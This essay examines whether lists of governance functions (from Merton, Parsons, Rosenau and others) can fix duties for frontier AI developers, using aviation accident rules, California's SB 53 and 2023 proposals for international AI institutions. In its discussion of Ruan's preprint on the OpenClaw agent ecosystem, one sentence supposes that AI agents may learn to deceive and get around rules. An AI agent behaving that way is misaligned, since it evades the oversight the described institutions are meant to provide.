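# Which functions a governance regime for AI developers must provide for safety

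## What a governance function is, and how it differs from a duty

Governance means steering a group's common affairs through rules, whether or not a government makes them. Political theorists have listed the tasks, or functions, that any system of governance must perform to last, such as making rules, checking that members keep them, and settling members' disputes. Other writers have used such lists to plan international institutions, and some now do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), which private companies develop. These lists leave open who carries out each task, whereas a rule for an AI company has to name the company, the act and usually the deadline. Writers disagree about how far a list of functions can settle such rules, partly because of the word "function" itself.

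### Three senses of "function"

Levy and Cancian's *Functional Analysis* lists loose definition among the main difficulties of the subject, because social scientists have often used one term for several things. "Function" can mean an effect, a purpose or a requirement.

*Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a biologist who says that the heart's function is to pump blood. The biologist is describing what the heart does for the body. The sociologist Robert Merton used the word in much the same way for societies. His definition, quoted in Elwell's *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, is that functions are the observed consequences that help a system to adapt or adjust, and dysfunctions are those that hinder it. Neither has to be intended. Merton's *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957) points out that the rain ceremonies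 of the Hopi do not produce rain but do bring the scattered members of a group together, and so may strengthen the group's sense of itself. Merton called an unintended and unrecognised effect of this kind a latent function, and an intended one a manifest function.

The people who hold the ceremony want rain, and in ordinary speech one could say that bringing rain is its function. Function in this sense means a purpose people have in mind, which can exist without the effect. Merton introduced his terms because sociologists kept confusing purpose with effect. The same confusion is easy to make about public bodies. A statute may give an agency the function of monitoring an industry, but the agency may never do it.

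A requirement is a stronger claim than an effect. Even if the ceremony does hold the group together, the group would not necessarily fall apart without it, because a feast or a market day might do as well. Merton, as Elwell reports, accepted that societies may have requirements of this sort, but he insisted that quite different arrangements can meet the same need. A different arrangement that would perform the same function is called a functional alternative. Showing that a system needs a task done therefore does not show that it needs the body that currently does the task.

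In all three senses, one has to ask which system the function serves. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins describes and then questions the common assumption that a thing performs its function by helping a larger system that contains it to do something or stay in some condition. A company's internal review board might do a great deal for the company's stability but very little for public safety.

A governance function is a task within a system of governance, described without specifying who performs it. Monitoring compliance is one example. Calling monitoring a function can mean that someone does it, that someone set up a body to do it, or that the system would fail if nobody did it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the last is about what governance must contain.

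### The form of a requirement and the form of a duty

A functional requirement has this form:

> System S reaches end E only if someone performs task F.

A duty has this one:

> Actor A must do X, for B, by time T.

The functional requirement, that a system reaches an end E only if someone performs a task F, is a claim about how the system works. A single system that reached E without anyone performing F would prove it false. The claim makes F necessary for E but not sufficient, so a regime could perform every task on a correct list and still not reach its end. Which tasks are necessary also depends on the end. Most of the theorists' lists concern persistence, the continued existence of a system over time, and a task that a regime needs in order to last may not be needed to prevent harm.

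A duty remains true even if A breaks it by doing nothing. It also contains four things that the functional requirement lacks: a particular actor, the word "must", a party for whom the actor acts, and a time. B can cover both the party who receives what A delivers and the party whom the delivery is meant to protect, and these are often different people. The duty does not mention E, so A can know exactly what it must do, and by when, without knowing what that is for.

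Anyone can meet the functional requirement, even without having the task in mind. Rosenau, in *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics*, gives the example of a market, where sellers want the highest price and buyers the lowest, and their separate bargains normally keep the market stable and orderly. No buyer or seller has a duty to keep it that way.

People slide from claims about functions to claims about duties because functions also involve an "ought". Manning (1998) observes in *Functional explanation* that things ought, in some sense, to perform their functions, and that failure to do so is a kind of error. But a heart that stops pumping has wronged nobody, whereas an airline that hides a crash has broken an obligation. Views about AI differ on whether some further argument can lead from the first kind of "ought" to the second.

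### An example: learning from air accidents

Civil aviation has both forms. The function is learning from accidents. Stated as a requirement, it is that air travel avoids repeating its disasters only if someone finds out why aircraft crash and passes the lessons on. This is a plausible claim about aviation, not one of its rules. The rules do show that the people who wrote them had this purpose. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets international standards for accident investigation. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the sole objective of an investigation under the annex is to produce information that helps prevent similar accidents, not to apportion blame.

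An American airline's duty is much more specific. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires the operator of an aircraft that has had an accident to notify the nearest office of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal investigator, immediately and by the fastest means available. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and records, as far as possible, until the Board takes custody of them or releases them, and file a report within ten days. Here A is the operator, X is the notice, B is the Board (and, indirectly, anyone who flies later) and T is "immediately".

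The rule also has to specify when the duty begins, and nobody could work out those details from the statement that aviation needs to learn from its accidents. An accident is an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Serious injury includes any that puts a person in hospital for more than 48 hours, if the stay begins within seven days of the injury. A bent fairing doesn't count as substantial damage, but a fire in flight requires immediate notice even if nobody is hurt.

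Nor could anyone tell from that statement who must notify investigators. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), any "person involved" who knows of the accident must notify investigators without delay. That phrase covers the aircraft's owner, crew, operator, designers, builders and maintainers, as well as air traffic control and staff of the national aviation authority. The American and European rules serve the same function but place the duty on different people.

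States have duties here too. When an aircraft from one member state of the Chicago Convention crashes in another, the state where it crashed must open an inquiry if the accident involves death, serious injury or a serious technical defect, according to *Accident Investigation*, a fact sheet from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The state in charge of the inquiry has thirty days to produce a preliminary report and should publish the final one within twelve months if it can. Each state must also set up an investigation authority independent of its other aviation authorities, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots.

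Several actors share the function of learning from accidents, and each has a duty to carry out part of it. An airline can fulfil its duty by reporting a crash as the rule requires, but if the investigators miss the cause, the industry learns nothing from it. Even a successful investigation ends in safety recommendations, which the European Union defines as proposals, so someone else has to act on them.

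A governance function gives the reason for the duties and sometimes marks their limits. For example, the duty to investigate an aircraft accident may not apply when there is little to learn. European investigators may decide not to open an inquiry into an accident to a manned aircraft of 2,250 kilograms or less if nobody died or was seriously injured, and they must consider what lessons they expect to draw when making that decision.

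### Governance, government and regimes

Governments make most of the rules in the aviation example, but governance does not require this. Rosenau, writing as the Cold War was ending and authority seemed to be moving away from national governments, distinguishes governance from government, though both are systems of rule with goals. A government backs its policies with formal authority and police powers. Governance rests on shared goals, which may or may not come from legal responsibilities, and does not necessarily need police powers to secure compliance. It works only if most of those it affects, or at least the most powerful of them, accept it, whereas a government can function despite wide opposition.

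Rosenau infers from this that governance always performs the functions that keep a system going, because if it did not, we would call the result anarchy or chaos. A government that fails to perform them is still a government, only a weak one. This definition of governance may be convenient for theory, but it is awkward for anyone assessing a set of rules for AI, because rules that failed would not count as governance. For that purpose, it is more useful to define governance as something that can perform its functions well or badly.

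Writers also differ on how much the word "governance" covers. *Global Governance as a Perspective on World Politics* (Dingwerth and Pattberg, 2006) surveys the literature and finds that some use it only for a way of coordinating people that differs from both markets and governments, while others use it for all forms of collective regulation together, from self-regulation to the authority of governments. The wider usage is needed for AI, because laws and the companies' own published policies apply to the same conduct. The paper adds that the study of global governance gives companies, campaigning organisations and scientific bodies the same importance as states. That point is about whom scholars should study and does not by itself give a company any obligation.

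A regime is narrower than governance. Rosenau, following Stephen Krasner's *International Regimes* (1983), defines it as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, spoken or unspoken, around which actors' expectations converge in a given area of international relations. Whaling, Antarctica and the use of radio frequencies each have a regime. For AI, it makes sense to drop the restriction to international relations and use "regime" for the rules, bodies and procedures, whether public, private or mixed, that govern one area of activity. A regime for AI developers could then include a treaty, a Californian statute and a company's own safety policy.

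### Frontier developers, and why the question arises for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define the term more precisely, each in its own way. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, bases its definition on the amount of computation used in training. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a collection of AI laws and policies, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including later rounds of training. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, and these companies have the heaviest obligations. Computation only approximates capability, and the state's Department of Technology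 must review the definitions every year. The National Law Review expects the law's reach to change as a result.

The question of functions and duties is pressing for AI because companies build the systems, and much of what anyone could know about the risks begins inside those companies. In the preamble to the act, the Californian legislature found that companies conduct internal research on the effects of their technology, that many publish safety policies voluntarily, and that not all report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. These findings come from lawmakers who wanted a reporting law, and they do not measure how much companies know that governments do not. But the act's design also suggests that knowledge of the risks begins inside companies. A large frontier developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made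 of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. An outsider would struggle to make such an assessment, since the models may never have been released.

Theorists wrote most of their lists of functions for states and the organisations that states create. Rosenau is a partial exception because he meant his list to apply to any lasting human system, local or global, but he too was writing about world politics. Theorists who included monitoring could usually assume that a state or an international secretariat would do it and that states would be monitored. With AI, the company that built a model can often monitor it most easily, but that company's conduct is also in question. A list of functions that does not specify who should perform them does not help with this problem.

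Some writers hold that theorists can identify what any lasting system of governance needs, and that people who design institutions should work from such a list. Others hold that international duties bind states, and reach companies only when a state imposes them in its own law. A third group disagrees with the second, holding that laws, codes and pledges can give companies duties directly, without a state first making an international promise. A fourth view is that no list of functions, however accurate, can settle what anyone in particular has a duty to do.

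## The view that every lasting system of governance must perform certain functions

In 1992, the political scientist James Rosenau listed functions that a system of governance must perform to last. His account suits AI governance fairly well because he wrote it for affairs that no single government controls.

### Four needs of any human system

According to Rosenau, any viable human system must cope with outside challenges, keep conflicts among its members from tearing it apart beyond repair, get the resources it needs to survive and do well, and set goals and policies. He calls these needs "ever present if a system is to persist intact through time".

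A system has these needs whether or not anyone has set up an organisation to meet them. National governments do much of this work openly, through constitutions and treaties. But Rosenau thought that ethnic movements, global markets and problems such as pollution and the drug trade had moved some authority away from governments, so that other activities now performed some of the functions of governance. One of his examples is Amnesty International, whose members each work on particular cases of illegal imprisonment or torture but together help to preserve a minimum of human rights across the world. Amnesty also has an executive committee that assigns the cases and reports on overall patterns. Rosenau considers the committee's work closer to governance, which he describes as order plus intention.

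Rosenau does not derive the four needs from anything more basic, and he does not test them. He introduces them as examples among "many necessary functions", so finding a fifth would not refute him, and a regime that provides for all four may still lack something it needs. Each need is plausible, partly because it is so general. For example, a group that has split for good no longer exists as that group, and one that cannot pay for its activities has to stop them.

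The end of the Cold War seems to fit the theory but does not test it. Among its causes, Rosenau names the bankruptcy of the Soviet economy and the arrival of problems, such as terrorism and AIDS, that rival superpowers were badly placed to handle. One can read these as failures to procure resources and to cope with external challenges. But anyone can find an unmet need in a system after it has collapsed, so a test would have to identify the unmet need first and then see whether the system fell.

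### A closed set of four

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons had already proposed four functions of his own, and he made a stronger claim for them. *It's Not What You Think* (Lidz and Staubmann, 2018) traces their history. In 1939 Parsons named two mechanisms that help a society function, the allocation of resources and social integration. In 1953, with Robert Bales and Edward Shils, he proposed four abstract functions as a more efficient tool than the long list of categories Bales had been using to study small groups. According to Almaraz (1979), Parsons's work on whole societies was joined to Bales's work on small groups with the help of "pattern variables", which are paired contrasts in how people approach a role, such as whether they treat everyone by the same standard or favour those with whom they have a particular tie. By 1956, in a book with Neil Smelser, Parsons was treating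 the four functions as a closed set.

*Talcott Parsons*, a lecture outline from Wilkes University, summarises most of these functions. Adaptation means securing resources from the environment and distributing them. Goal attainment means setting priorities among goals and mobilising resources to reach them. Integration means coordinating the members and keeping their relations workable. Pattern maintenance, which Parsons also called latency, means preserving the system's values and making sure its members keep acting on them.

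There are four functions because a task can concern either the system's environment or its internal affairs, and can either supply means or achieve ends. Adaptation supplies means from the environment, and goal attainment achieves ends there. Integration achieves internal ends, and pattern maintenance maintains the internal means. Every task falls into one of these categories, so Parsons could say, in a passage that Citizendium's *Talcott Parsons* quotes, that the four problems allow systems of action to be "exhaustively analyzed".

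This shows that the classification is complete, but not that every category must be filled. A librarian can sort all books into fiction and non-fiction without proving that a library needs both. Parsons (1971), in *Action Systems and Social Systems*, writes of functions "which we impute to all systems of action", meaning that the analyst attributes them to the system. Almaraz likewise describes the scheme as a conceptual tool for finding one's way in reality.

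The two lists overlap but do not match:

| Need in Rosenau | Nearest function in Parsons | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Cope with external challenges | Adaptation, in part | A hostile outsider may call for a collective decision, which belongs to goal attainment |
| Keep members' conflicts from tearing the system apart | Integration | Integration also includes everyday coordination among members who are not in conflict |
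| Procure resources | Adaptation | Adaptation also includes distributing the resources |
| Frame goals and policies | Goal attainment | Goal attainment also includes mobilising resources to reach the goals |
| None of the four | Pattern maintenance | Rosenau thinks order depends on shared ideas, but does not list keeping them alive |

The largest difference between Rosenau's list and Parsons's is pattern maintenance, Parsons's fourth function, which Rosenau does not name. His open list could still include it, because he argues in the same chapter that the Cold War could not have lasted more than four decades unless people on both sides had believed they were in an aggressive competition.

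Critics have long accused Parsons of favouring stability over conflict and of mistaking American society for society in general. Lidz and Staubmann reply that the functions in his later work are abstract dimensions of action, which do not favour any kind of society. This may well answer the charge of bias, but it makes the scheme less useful as a list of requirements. Every system has each dimension to some degree, as every object has a length, and the scheme contains no standard for judging when a system has too little of one, such as integration.

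### What it means to last, and for whom

The political scientist David Easton asked how political systems continue to exist, which they can do even while changing almost beyond recognition. In *The Political System* (1953), he had argued that no society can exist without some mechanism, however crude, for reaching authoritative decisions about who gets what. He later described politics as a loop. According to doc.surf's *systems theory in political science*, changes in society produce demands and support, these lead to decisions, and the effects of those decisions give rise to new demands and support.

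On this account, a system is in trouble when demands put too much stress on it or when support runs out. Easton's *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965) separates support for the political community, for the regime and for the authorities. People can want their leaders gone and still accept the rules for choosing leaders. In *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems* (1957), Easton called his discussion "a mere orientation to the problem of theory".

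Easton's distinction matters for AI because the rules are still changing quickly. Suppose a statute replaces a set of voluntary pledges but covers the same companies and keeps much the same tests. Easton could say that the system persisted by changing. Rosenau's phrase "persist intact" leaves it unclear whether the old regime survived, and so whether it had met its needs.

Ougaard (1999), in *Approaching the Global Polity*, also divides functional arguments about world politics by whether the functions serve the economy or the persistence of society as a whole. According to the economic arguments, governments or international bodies can be expected to supply what markets need but cannot supply for themselves, such as a monetary system, property rights or common weights and measures. Free-market economists and Marxists reason in much the same way here. Rosenau's argument is about persistence,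 as is that of the Marxist Nicos Poulantzas, who thought the state's overall function is to hold a society together.

Ougaard finds functional arguments most convincing for a core of basic needs. For example, states share a strong interest in stopping dangerous infectious diseases from crossing borders, so one should expect them to cooperate. Explanations that appeal to social order are less convincing because they require more doubtful assumptions about what a society needs to survive. He notes that a cynic could argue that a local war far from the main economies threatens neither world trade nor the general stability of international society. Outside the core, one has to ask for whom a need is critical and how much bargaining power that party has, because even a real need produces an institution only if people with enough power act on it.

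Economic arguments and arguments about persistence could both support a regime for AI developers. An economic argument might be that business customers will not buy models without common testing standards, while an argument about persistence might be that society could not withstand certain misuses of AI. The two could easily lead to different regimes, since a standard that satisfies customers may do little to protect people who are not customers.

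### Necessary conditions for a different end

Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, also list necessary conditions, but for governing global catastrophic risks effectively. They count a risk as catastrophic if it is likely to harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars, and AI whose goals conflict with ours ("unaligned" AI) is one of their eighteen examples. They argue that most proposals start from a favoured form of governance and apply it to the world, when they should start from what the world needs.

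Their own starting point is that both the world and its major risks are complex adaptive networks. These are systems of many parts that keep adjusting to one another, with no central control, in which a small change can spread and grow without warning. Fisher and Sandberg infer five conditions from this:

- **Recognition.** Those who govern accept that certainty and full control are usually out of reach, and that their own institutions are part of the system and may even threaten its stability.
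- **Flexibility and speed.** They can make and change decisions quickly, because the system can change quickly.
- **Integrated monitoring and action.** They watch the system and act on what they see, as health officials do when they trace and isolate the contacts of infected people.
- **Cooperation and coordination.** Individuals, groups and states work together, since monitoring and quick action are hard to achieve otherwise.
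- **Resilience and preparedness.** They invest beforehand in recovering from sudden change or adapting to it.

Fisher and Sandberg, like Rosenau, leave their list open. They say that there may be more conditions and that meeting all five may not be enough. They score fourteen proposed approaches to governance and find that three meet every condition. The scores reflect their reading of the proposals, not evidence that the approaches prevented disasters, so they do not show that the conditions are necessary. The case for necessity rests on the inference from how complex networks behave, and that inference is stronger for some conditions than for others. It is hard to see how anyone could deliberately contain a fast-moving risk without monitoring it, but a slow or well-understood risk might not require a very fast response.

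Rosenau's four needs do not include monitoring, and Fisher and Sandberg's five conditions do not include procuring resources or framing goals. The lists differ partly because Rosenau's is about what a system needs to last, while Fisher and Sandberg's is about what it needs to prevent a catastrophe. A body that contained one emergency and then dissolved could have prevented a catastrophe without lasting. The two ends overlap somewhat, because a regime that cannot adapt to a shock may fail both to survive it and to protect people from it.

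### Filling in the list for frontier developers

Suppose several frontier developers, some governments and a few independent testing groups form a regime. Before releasing a new model, each developer tests it for dangerous capabilities and shares the results with the others. Rosenau's four needs would then look something like this.

The obvious external challenge is a developer outside the regime that trains a comparable model, skips the tests and releases months earlier, so that members begin to question the wait. The regime could recruit the outsider, ask governments to keep its model off the market, or speed up its own tests so that members lose less time. Any of these might preserve the regime, and Rosenau's list gives no reason to prefer one to another. The choice could matter a great deal for safety, particularly if faster tests miss more problems.

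The main source of conflict among members is the race to release first, because each developer worries that the others will cut their testing short to win it. Inspections or common release dates might reduce this worry. But managing conflict, as a function, only requires keeping it from breaking up the regime. If all the members cut their tests by the same amount and none of them minds, the race no longer threatens the regime, though it may still threaten everyone else.

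The regime also needs the expertise to test models and the money to pay for staff and computing power. Developers have a great deal of both, so they are a natural source, but a regime that depends on them for its budget may find it difficult to report problems with their models. Rosenau's list includes resources but does not distinguish between sources that leave testers independent and those that do not.

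Finally, the members need goals and policies. Rosenau's theory doesn't specify which ones, but here they would include agreed risk thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability or danger at which a developer must do something further, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. The members might agree that nobody will release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. They would still have to decide what counts as substantial help, which test measures it and who judges the result.

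Parsons's scheme would add pattern maintenance, which here means that someone would have to pass on the reasons for the agreement. The engineers and executives who made it will eventually leave, and their successors may see it as an old promise that slows them down. Fisher and Sandberg's conditions would add monitoring after release and a plan for responding if a dangerous model gets out anyway.

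These additions make the list more useful as a checklist. It might prompt a group that had thought only about thresholds to ask who will pay for the tests. But the answers have to come from evidence about the models, judgements about how much risk is acceptable, and bargaining among parties with unequal power.

### Lasting without protecting anyone

A regime could perform every function it needs to survive and still leave people no safer. Rosenau's account is consistent with this, because he separates describing an order from judging it and allows that any moment in history can count as an international order "no matter how undesirable it may be".

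The Cold War, Rosenau's main example of a lasting order, included an arms race and the Cuban missile crisis, but also arms control, which the superpowers ranked above other issues. According to Rosenau, disputes over the emigration of Jews from the Soviet Union affected trade talks but never interrupted the arms control negotiations. Keeping the most dangerous conflict under control probably made people safer. But the same order kept East Germans behind a guarded border, and East German officials' enforcement of the laws that kept them there was also, in his terms, an activity designed to maintain the order.

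A defender of the theory can reply that persistence still matters because a regime that has collapsed protects nobody. This reply is strong when the danger is long-lasting and nothing better would replace the regime, but weaker when a poor regime blocks a better one. For example, developers might cite their membership of a lenient scheme as a reason not to pass a law, and the scheme could do more harm the longer it lasted. Data on which institutions survive would settle the question only if they also showed what those institutions prevented.

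So the theory bears on safety only if we add the premise that this particular regime reduces harm while it lasts. That premise concerns what the regime requires of its members and whether they comply, and it doesn't follow from the fact that the regime has performed the functions it needs to last.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

A more basic worry is that the theory may be true only by definition. On Rosenau's definition, rules that fail to perform the functions do not count as governance, so nobody could find a case of governance that failed to perform them. Saying that governance performs these functions would be like saying that bachelors are unmarried, and research on treaties or AI companies could not count for or against it.

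Rosenau treats part of the matter as open. He says that a main task for researchers is to find out how far the functions of governance are performed in world politics without the institutions of government. They might find, for example, that insurers or professional networks do the work one would expect from a ministry. That would show who performs the functions, but it would not test whether a system needs them to last, because Rosenau's definition would lead researchers to say that a system in which nobody performed them had no governance.

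Rosenau's remarks about governments show how one might test the claim that only systems that perform these functions last. He observes that many deeply divided countries have formal authorities that cannot function effectively, which he calls governments without governance. These governments sometimes last a long time. If "system" meant the formal government, they would be evidence against the claim. Rosenau avoids this result by distinguishing government from governance. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that whether the claim holds depends heavily on what one counts as the system.

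In a footnote, Ougaard maintains that social scientists can use functional explanations without circular reasoning. Here, that requires defining persistence and the functions separately. For a regime over AI developers, persistence could mean that the members still meet and run the agreed tests after five years. Coping with external challenges could mean that the regime responded within a set time when an outsider released an untested model. Researchers could then compare regimes that responded with regimes that did not. They should not infer from a regime's survival that it coped.

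With the terms defined this way, the claim could be false. A regime might ignore an outsider and last anyway, perhaps because its members valued the good publicity. This makes the claim less certain than it was under Rosenau's definition, but more useful to someone who has to build a regime.

### The four functions applied to societies of AI agents

A recent application of Parsons's scheme to AI runs into a similar difficulty. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), a preprint, uses the scheme to assess OpenClaw, an ecosystem of AI agents that individuals and organisations deploy on the internet. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. OpenClaw's agents can acquire new skills from an open registry. More than 770,000 of them have registered on a social network called Moltbook, though only about 12 per cent were active during the period covered by an earlier study.

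Ruan divides each of the four functions into four, which gives sixteen institutions that a society of agents should develop, including a judicial institution for settling disputes and one that manages the quality of agents' skills. He then divides each of the sixteen into four and checks whether public documents show that OpenClaw has each of the resulting sixty-four elements. He finds at most 19 per cent of them, or 17 to 30 per cent under different assumptions. The ecosystem had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and nothing coordinated the parts that existed.

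The score measures OpenClaw against the scheme, so it cannot show that the scheme is right. Ruan himself calls the mapping an organisational heuristic and "not a falsifiable empirical claim". He also says the scheme specifies what to build and does not predict that agents will comply, since some may learn to deceive and get around the rules.

Ruan holds that a society of agents must develop some institutions under all four functions to stay viable. He treats the stronger claim, that it needs all sixteen institutions, as a design recommendation, and he describes two findings that would weaken it. The first is an ecosystem that kept up cooperation and stayed aligned with human values with fewer than eight of the institutions, spread over at least three functions. The second is several independent ecosystems that remained stable with no institutions under one of the functions. Ruan thus gives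 critics more to look for than Rosenau does.

But the preprint also has a way to dismiss counterexamples, much like Rosenau's. OpenClaw had over two million monthly users despite its low score, and Ruan concludes that it is not yet a social system in Parsons's full sense. OpenClaw appeared only in late 2025, so its survival so far proves little. If it were still thriving in ten years with the same gaps, a defender of the theory should count that as evidence against it rather than repeat that OpenClaw was never a society.

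Ruan may also have a conflict of interest. He works at the NetX Foundation, and his companion working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), presents NetX's blockchain and token as infrastructure for governing agents, organised around the same four functions. A finding that agent societies lack such infrastructure helps the case for that product. The finding could still be correct, but the connection is a reason for someone else to repeat the scoring.

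The preprint concerns agents, not the companies that develop AI models. OpenClaw's agents belong to many different users, and the sixteen institutions are meant to govern how the agents deal with one another and keep them under human oversight. A frontier developer has employees, investors and a home jurisdiction, and it raises different problems for a regime, such as a race to release models or a reluctance to share test results. Even if every society of agents needed all sixteen institutions, showing what a regime for developers needs would require a separate argument.

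## The view that international institutions should be designed from a list of functions

Rosenau asked what a system of governance needs in order to last. People who plan international institutions usually start from the work they think the world needs done, then ask what kind of organisation could do it. This reasoning is much older than AI, and two influential 2023 lists of functions for international AI governance follow it.

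### Letting the task decide the organisation

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British political theorist, made the classic argument for designing international institutions around functions in *A Working Peace System* (1943), when governments were planning for the end of the Second World War. He wanted countries to start from particular tasks they had in common and give each task its own organisation, rather than draft a constitution for a world federation. Each organisation's membership and powers would depend on its task. Railways could have a separate authority for each continent, shipping would need one that linked continents, and aviation and broadcasting would need worldwide ones.

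Mitrany also had a political reason for designing institutions around functions. Governments that would never surrender their sovereignty as a whole might still hand over a little authority for a practical purpose, and he hoped the habit of working together would make war less likely.

Mitrany's argument works best when a task has clear boundaries, as running a railway does, and is harder to apply to AI. The few countries that make advanced chips and the machinery for producing them might be enough if the task is to keep those chips away from certain buyers. But almost every country has a stake if the task is to deal with harm from a model that anyone can use. Mitrany's principle leads to different results in the two cases, and someone has to choose the task before the principle can be applied.

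The American political scientist Harold Jacobson classified what international organisations do in *Networks of Interdependence* (1979). He distinguished five functions:

- **Informational:** gathering, analysing and sharing data and points of view.
- **Normative:** declaring standards that do not bind anyone in law.
- **Rule-creating:** drafting treaties and other rules that do bind.
- **Rule-supervisory:** checking that those who accepted the rules comply with them.
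- **Operational:** using the organisation's own resources, for example to give technical assistance or deploy troops.

An organisation can perform one of these functions without the others, and Jacobson's classification doesn't imply that every area of world politics needs all five. His distinction between declaring standards and creating binding rules is still useful for reading the AI lists, which don't always separate the two clearly.

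Lawrence Finkelstein's list, in *What Is Global Governance?* (1995), is longer and looser. He defined global governance as governing, without sovereign authority, relationships that cross national borders, or as doing internationally what governments do at home. His examples include exchanging information, promoting principles and shared knowledge, settling disputes, forming and running regimes, adopting rules, allocating resources, giving technical assistance, providing emergency relief and keeping the peace. Like Jacobson, he was describing activities that people already carried out, perhaps badly. The political scientist Craig Murphy later argued that much of global governance is poorly done.

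In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that states create and keep regimes because regimes give governments information about one another, make agreements easier to negotiate and make promises easier to believe. Without regimes, states would miss bargains that could benefit them all, much as a buyer may refuse a good used car because the seller can't prove it is good. These benefits come only after a regime exists, but they can explain why it was created because governments foresee them and create the regime to get them.

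Keohane's argument does not show that regimes are necessary, since states may get the same benefits another way or fail to cooperate despite a shared interest. The benefits he describes also go mainly to the states that join. Two governments might value an AI agreement because it assures each that the other isn't racing ahead, even if it does little for anyone else's safety.

Jacobson and Finkelstein describe work that organisations do, while Keohane explains why states want some of it done. Mitrany comes closest to claiming that something is required, because he thought an organisation had to suit its task. But this requirement concerns the organisation's form, and it applies only once people have agreed that the task needs doing.

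### Eight functions and four model institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problems that highly capable, general-purpose AI creates across borders. People in one country can use a model from another, and the effects of accidents or misuse can spread, so a state can't fully protect itself by regulating only its own companies. Governments may also regulate too little because they fear falling behind their rivals. The countries that could gain most from AI may also lack the computing power or training to use it, and conflicting national rules may slow its spread.

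From these problems they derive eight functions. Four concern research, development and the spread of technology:

- conducting or supporting AI safety research;
- building consensus on opportunities and risks;
- developing frontier AI;
- distributing cutting-edge AI and enabling access to it, including through education and infrastructure.

The other four concern international rules and their enforcement:

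- setting safety norms and standards;
- supporting the implementation of standards;
- monitoring compliance, through audits, evaluations, certificates or licences;
- controlling inputs, such as models, data and computing power.

They call this list non-exhaustive and write that international efforts "might require" the functions, a weaker claim than Rosenau's. They also allow governments, companies and civil society to share the work.

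A matrix in the paper shows whether each of the eight functions serves each of four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risks. Of the thirty-two cells, nine contain "yes", fifteen "no" and eight "maybe".

Safety is the only objective for which no function is rated "no", but it also has five of the eight "maybes". Building consensus, setting standards and helping people to implement them are each rated "yes" for safety. Safety research, developing frontier AI, distributing access, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs are each rated "maybe". Of the other three "maybes", two are for developing frontier AI, which might help to spread the technology or manage geopolitical risks, and one is for distributing access, which might also help with geopolitical risks.

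Ho and colleagues say that an international effort on safety research could help if it made research faster or extended its reach, but it could also draw researchers away from the companies where they already work on safety. The safety benefit of controlling inputs is also uncertain, because the chips and data that go into a dangerous model have many harmless uses. Developing AI jointly, or giving people access to safe versions of it, might become more useful for safety if falling costs put dangerous systems within reach of many more groups.

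The "maybe" for monitoring is harder to accept. A standard that nobody checks protects people only if developers follow it anyway, so if setting standards definitely serves safety, checking compliance would seem to serve it at least as well. National regulators could do the checking, which would leave international monitoring useful mainly for agreements between rival states. The matrix is consistent with this, because it gives monitoring a "yes" for managing geopolitical risks. But this would work only if national regulators are able and willing to check their own country's companies.

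Ho and colleagues then group the functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries implement them and possibly monitor compliance, with precedents in civil aviation and nuclear energy. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop AI and widen access to it, as Gavi, a public-private partnership, widens access to vaccines. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models, as CERN does for physicists with its particle accelerators.

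The case for the AI Safety Project depends on a single cell of the matrix, the "maybe" that links safety research to safety. Developing frontier AI, which is half of the Collaborative's work, also has no definite "yes" for any objective. Either proposal may still be worth pursuing if its uncertain benefit is large, but the functions alone cannot justify the institutions. One also has to estimate how likely each benefit is and what it would cost.

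Ho and colleagues also list the main obstacles. Politics could distort the Commission's work, and scientific knowledge of the risks is limited. The Governance Organization would have to persuade states to join and keep its standards up to date. The Collaborative would spread technology that people can misuse, and the Safety Project might not get access to the models. Frontier developers largely control that access. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they presumably had direct knowledge of the problem, though their employers also had an interest in how any such institution would turn out.

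### The UN advisory body's seven functions

The UN Secretary-General appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), appeared in December. It takes what it calls a "form follows function" approach and declines, at that stage, to recommend any single model of institution, which is close to Mitrany's method. It gives seven functions, here in shortened form:

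1. Regularly assess where AI is heading and what it implies.
2. Make different governance efforts compatible and ground them in international norms, through a framework endorsed at the UN.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Facilitate the development and use of AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Promote international collaboration on talent, computing power, data and AI-enabled public goods.
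6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response.
7. Compliance and accountability based on norms.

Versions of the list differ on whether the last function refers to "norms" or "binding norms". The published interim report uses "Compliance and accountability based on norms" in both its table of contents and the section heading. GPD and ECNL (2024), two civil-society organisations that commented on the report, repeat that wording. A press release from the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) describes the function as "developing binding accountability norms".

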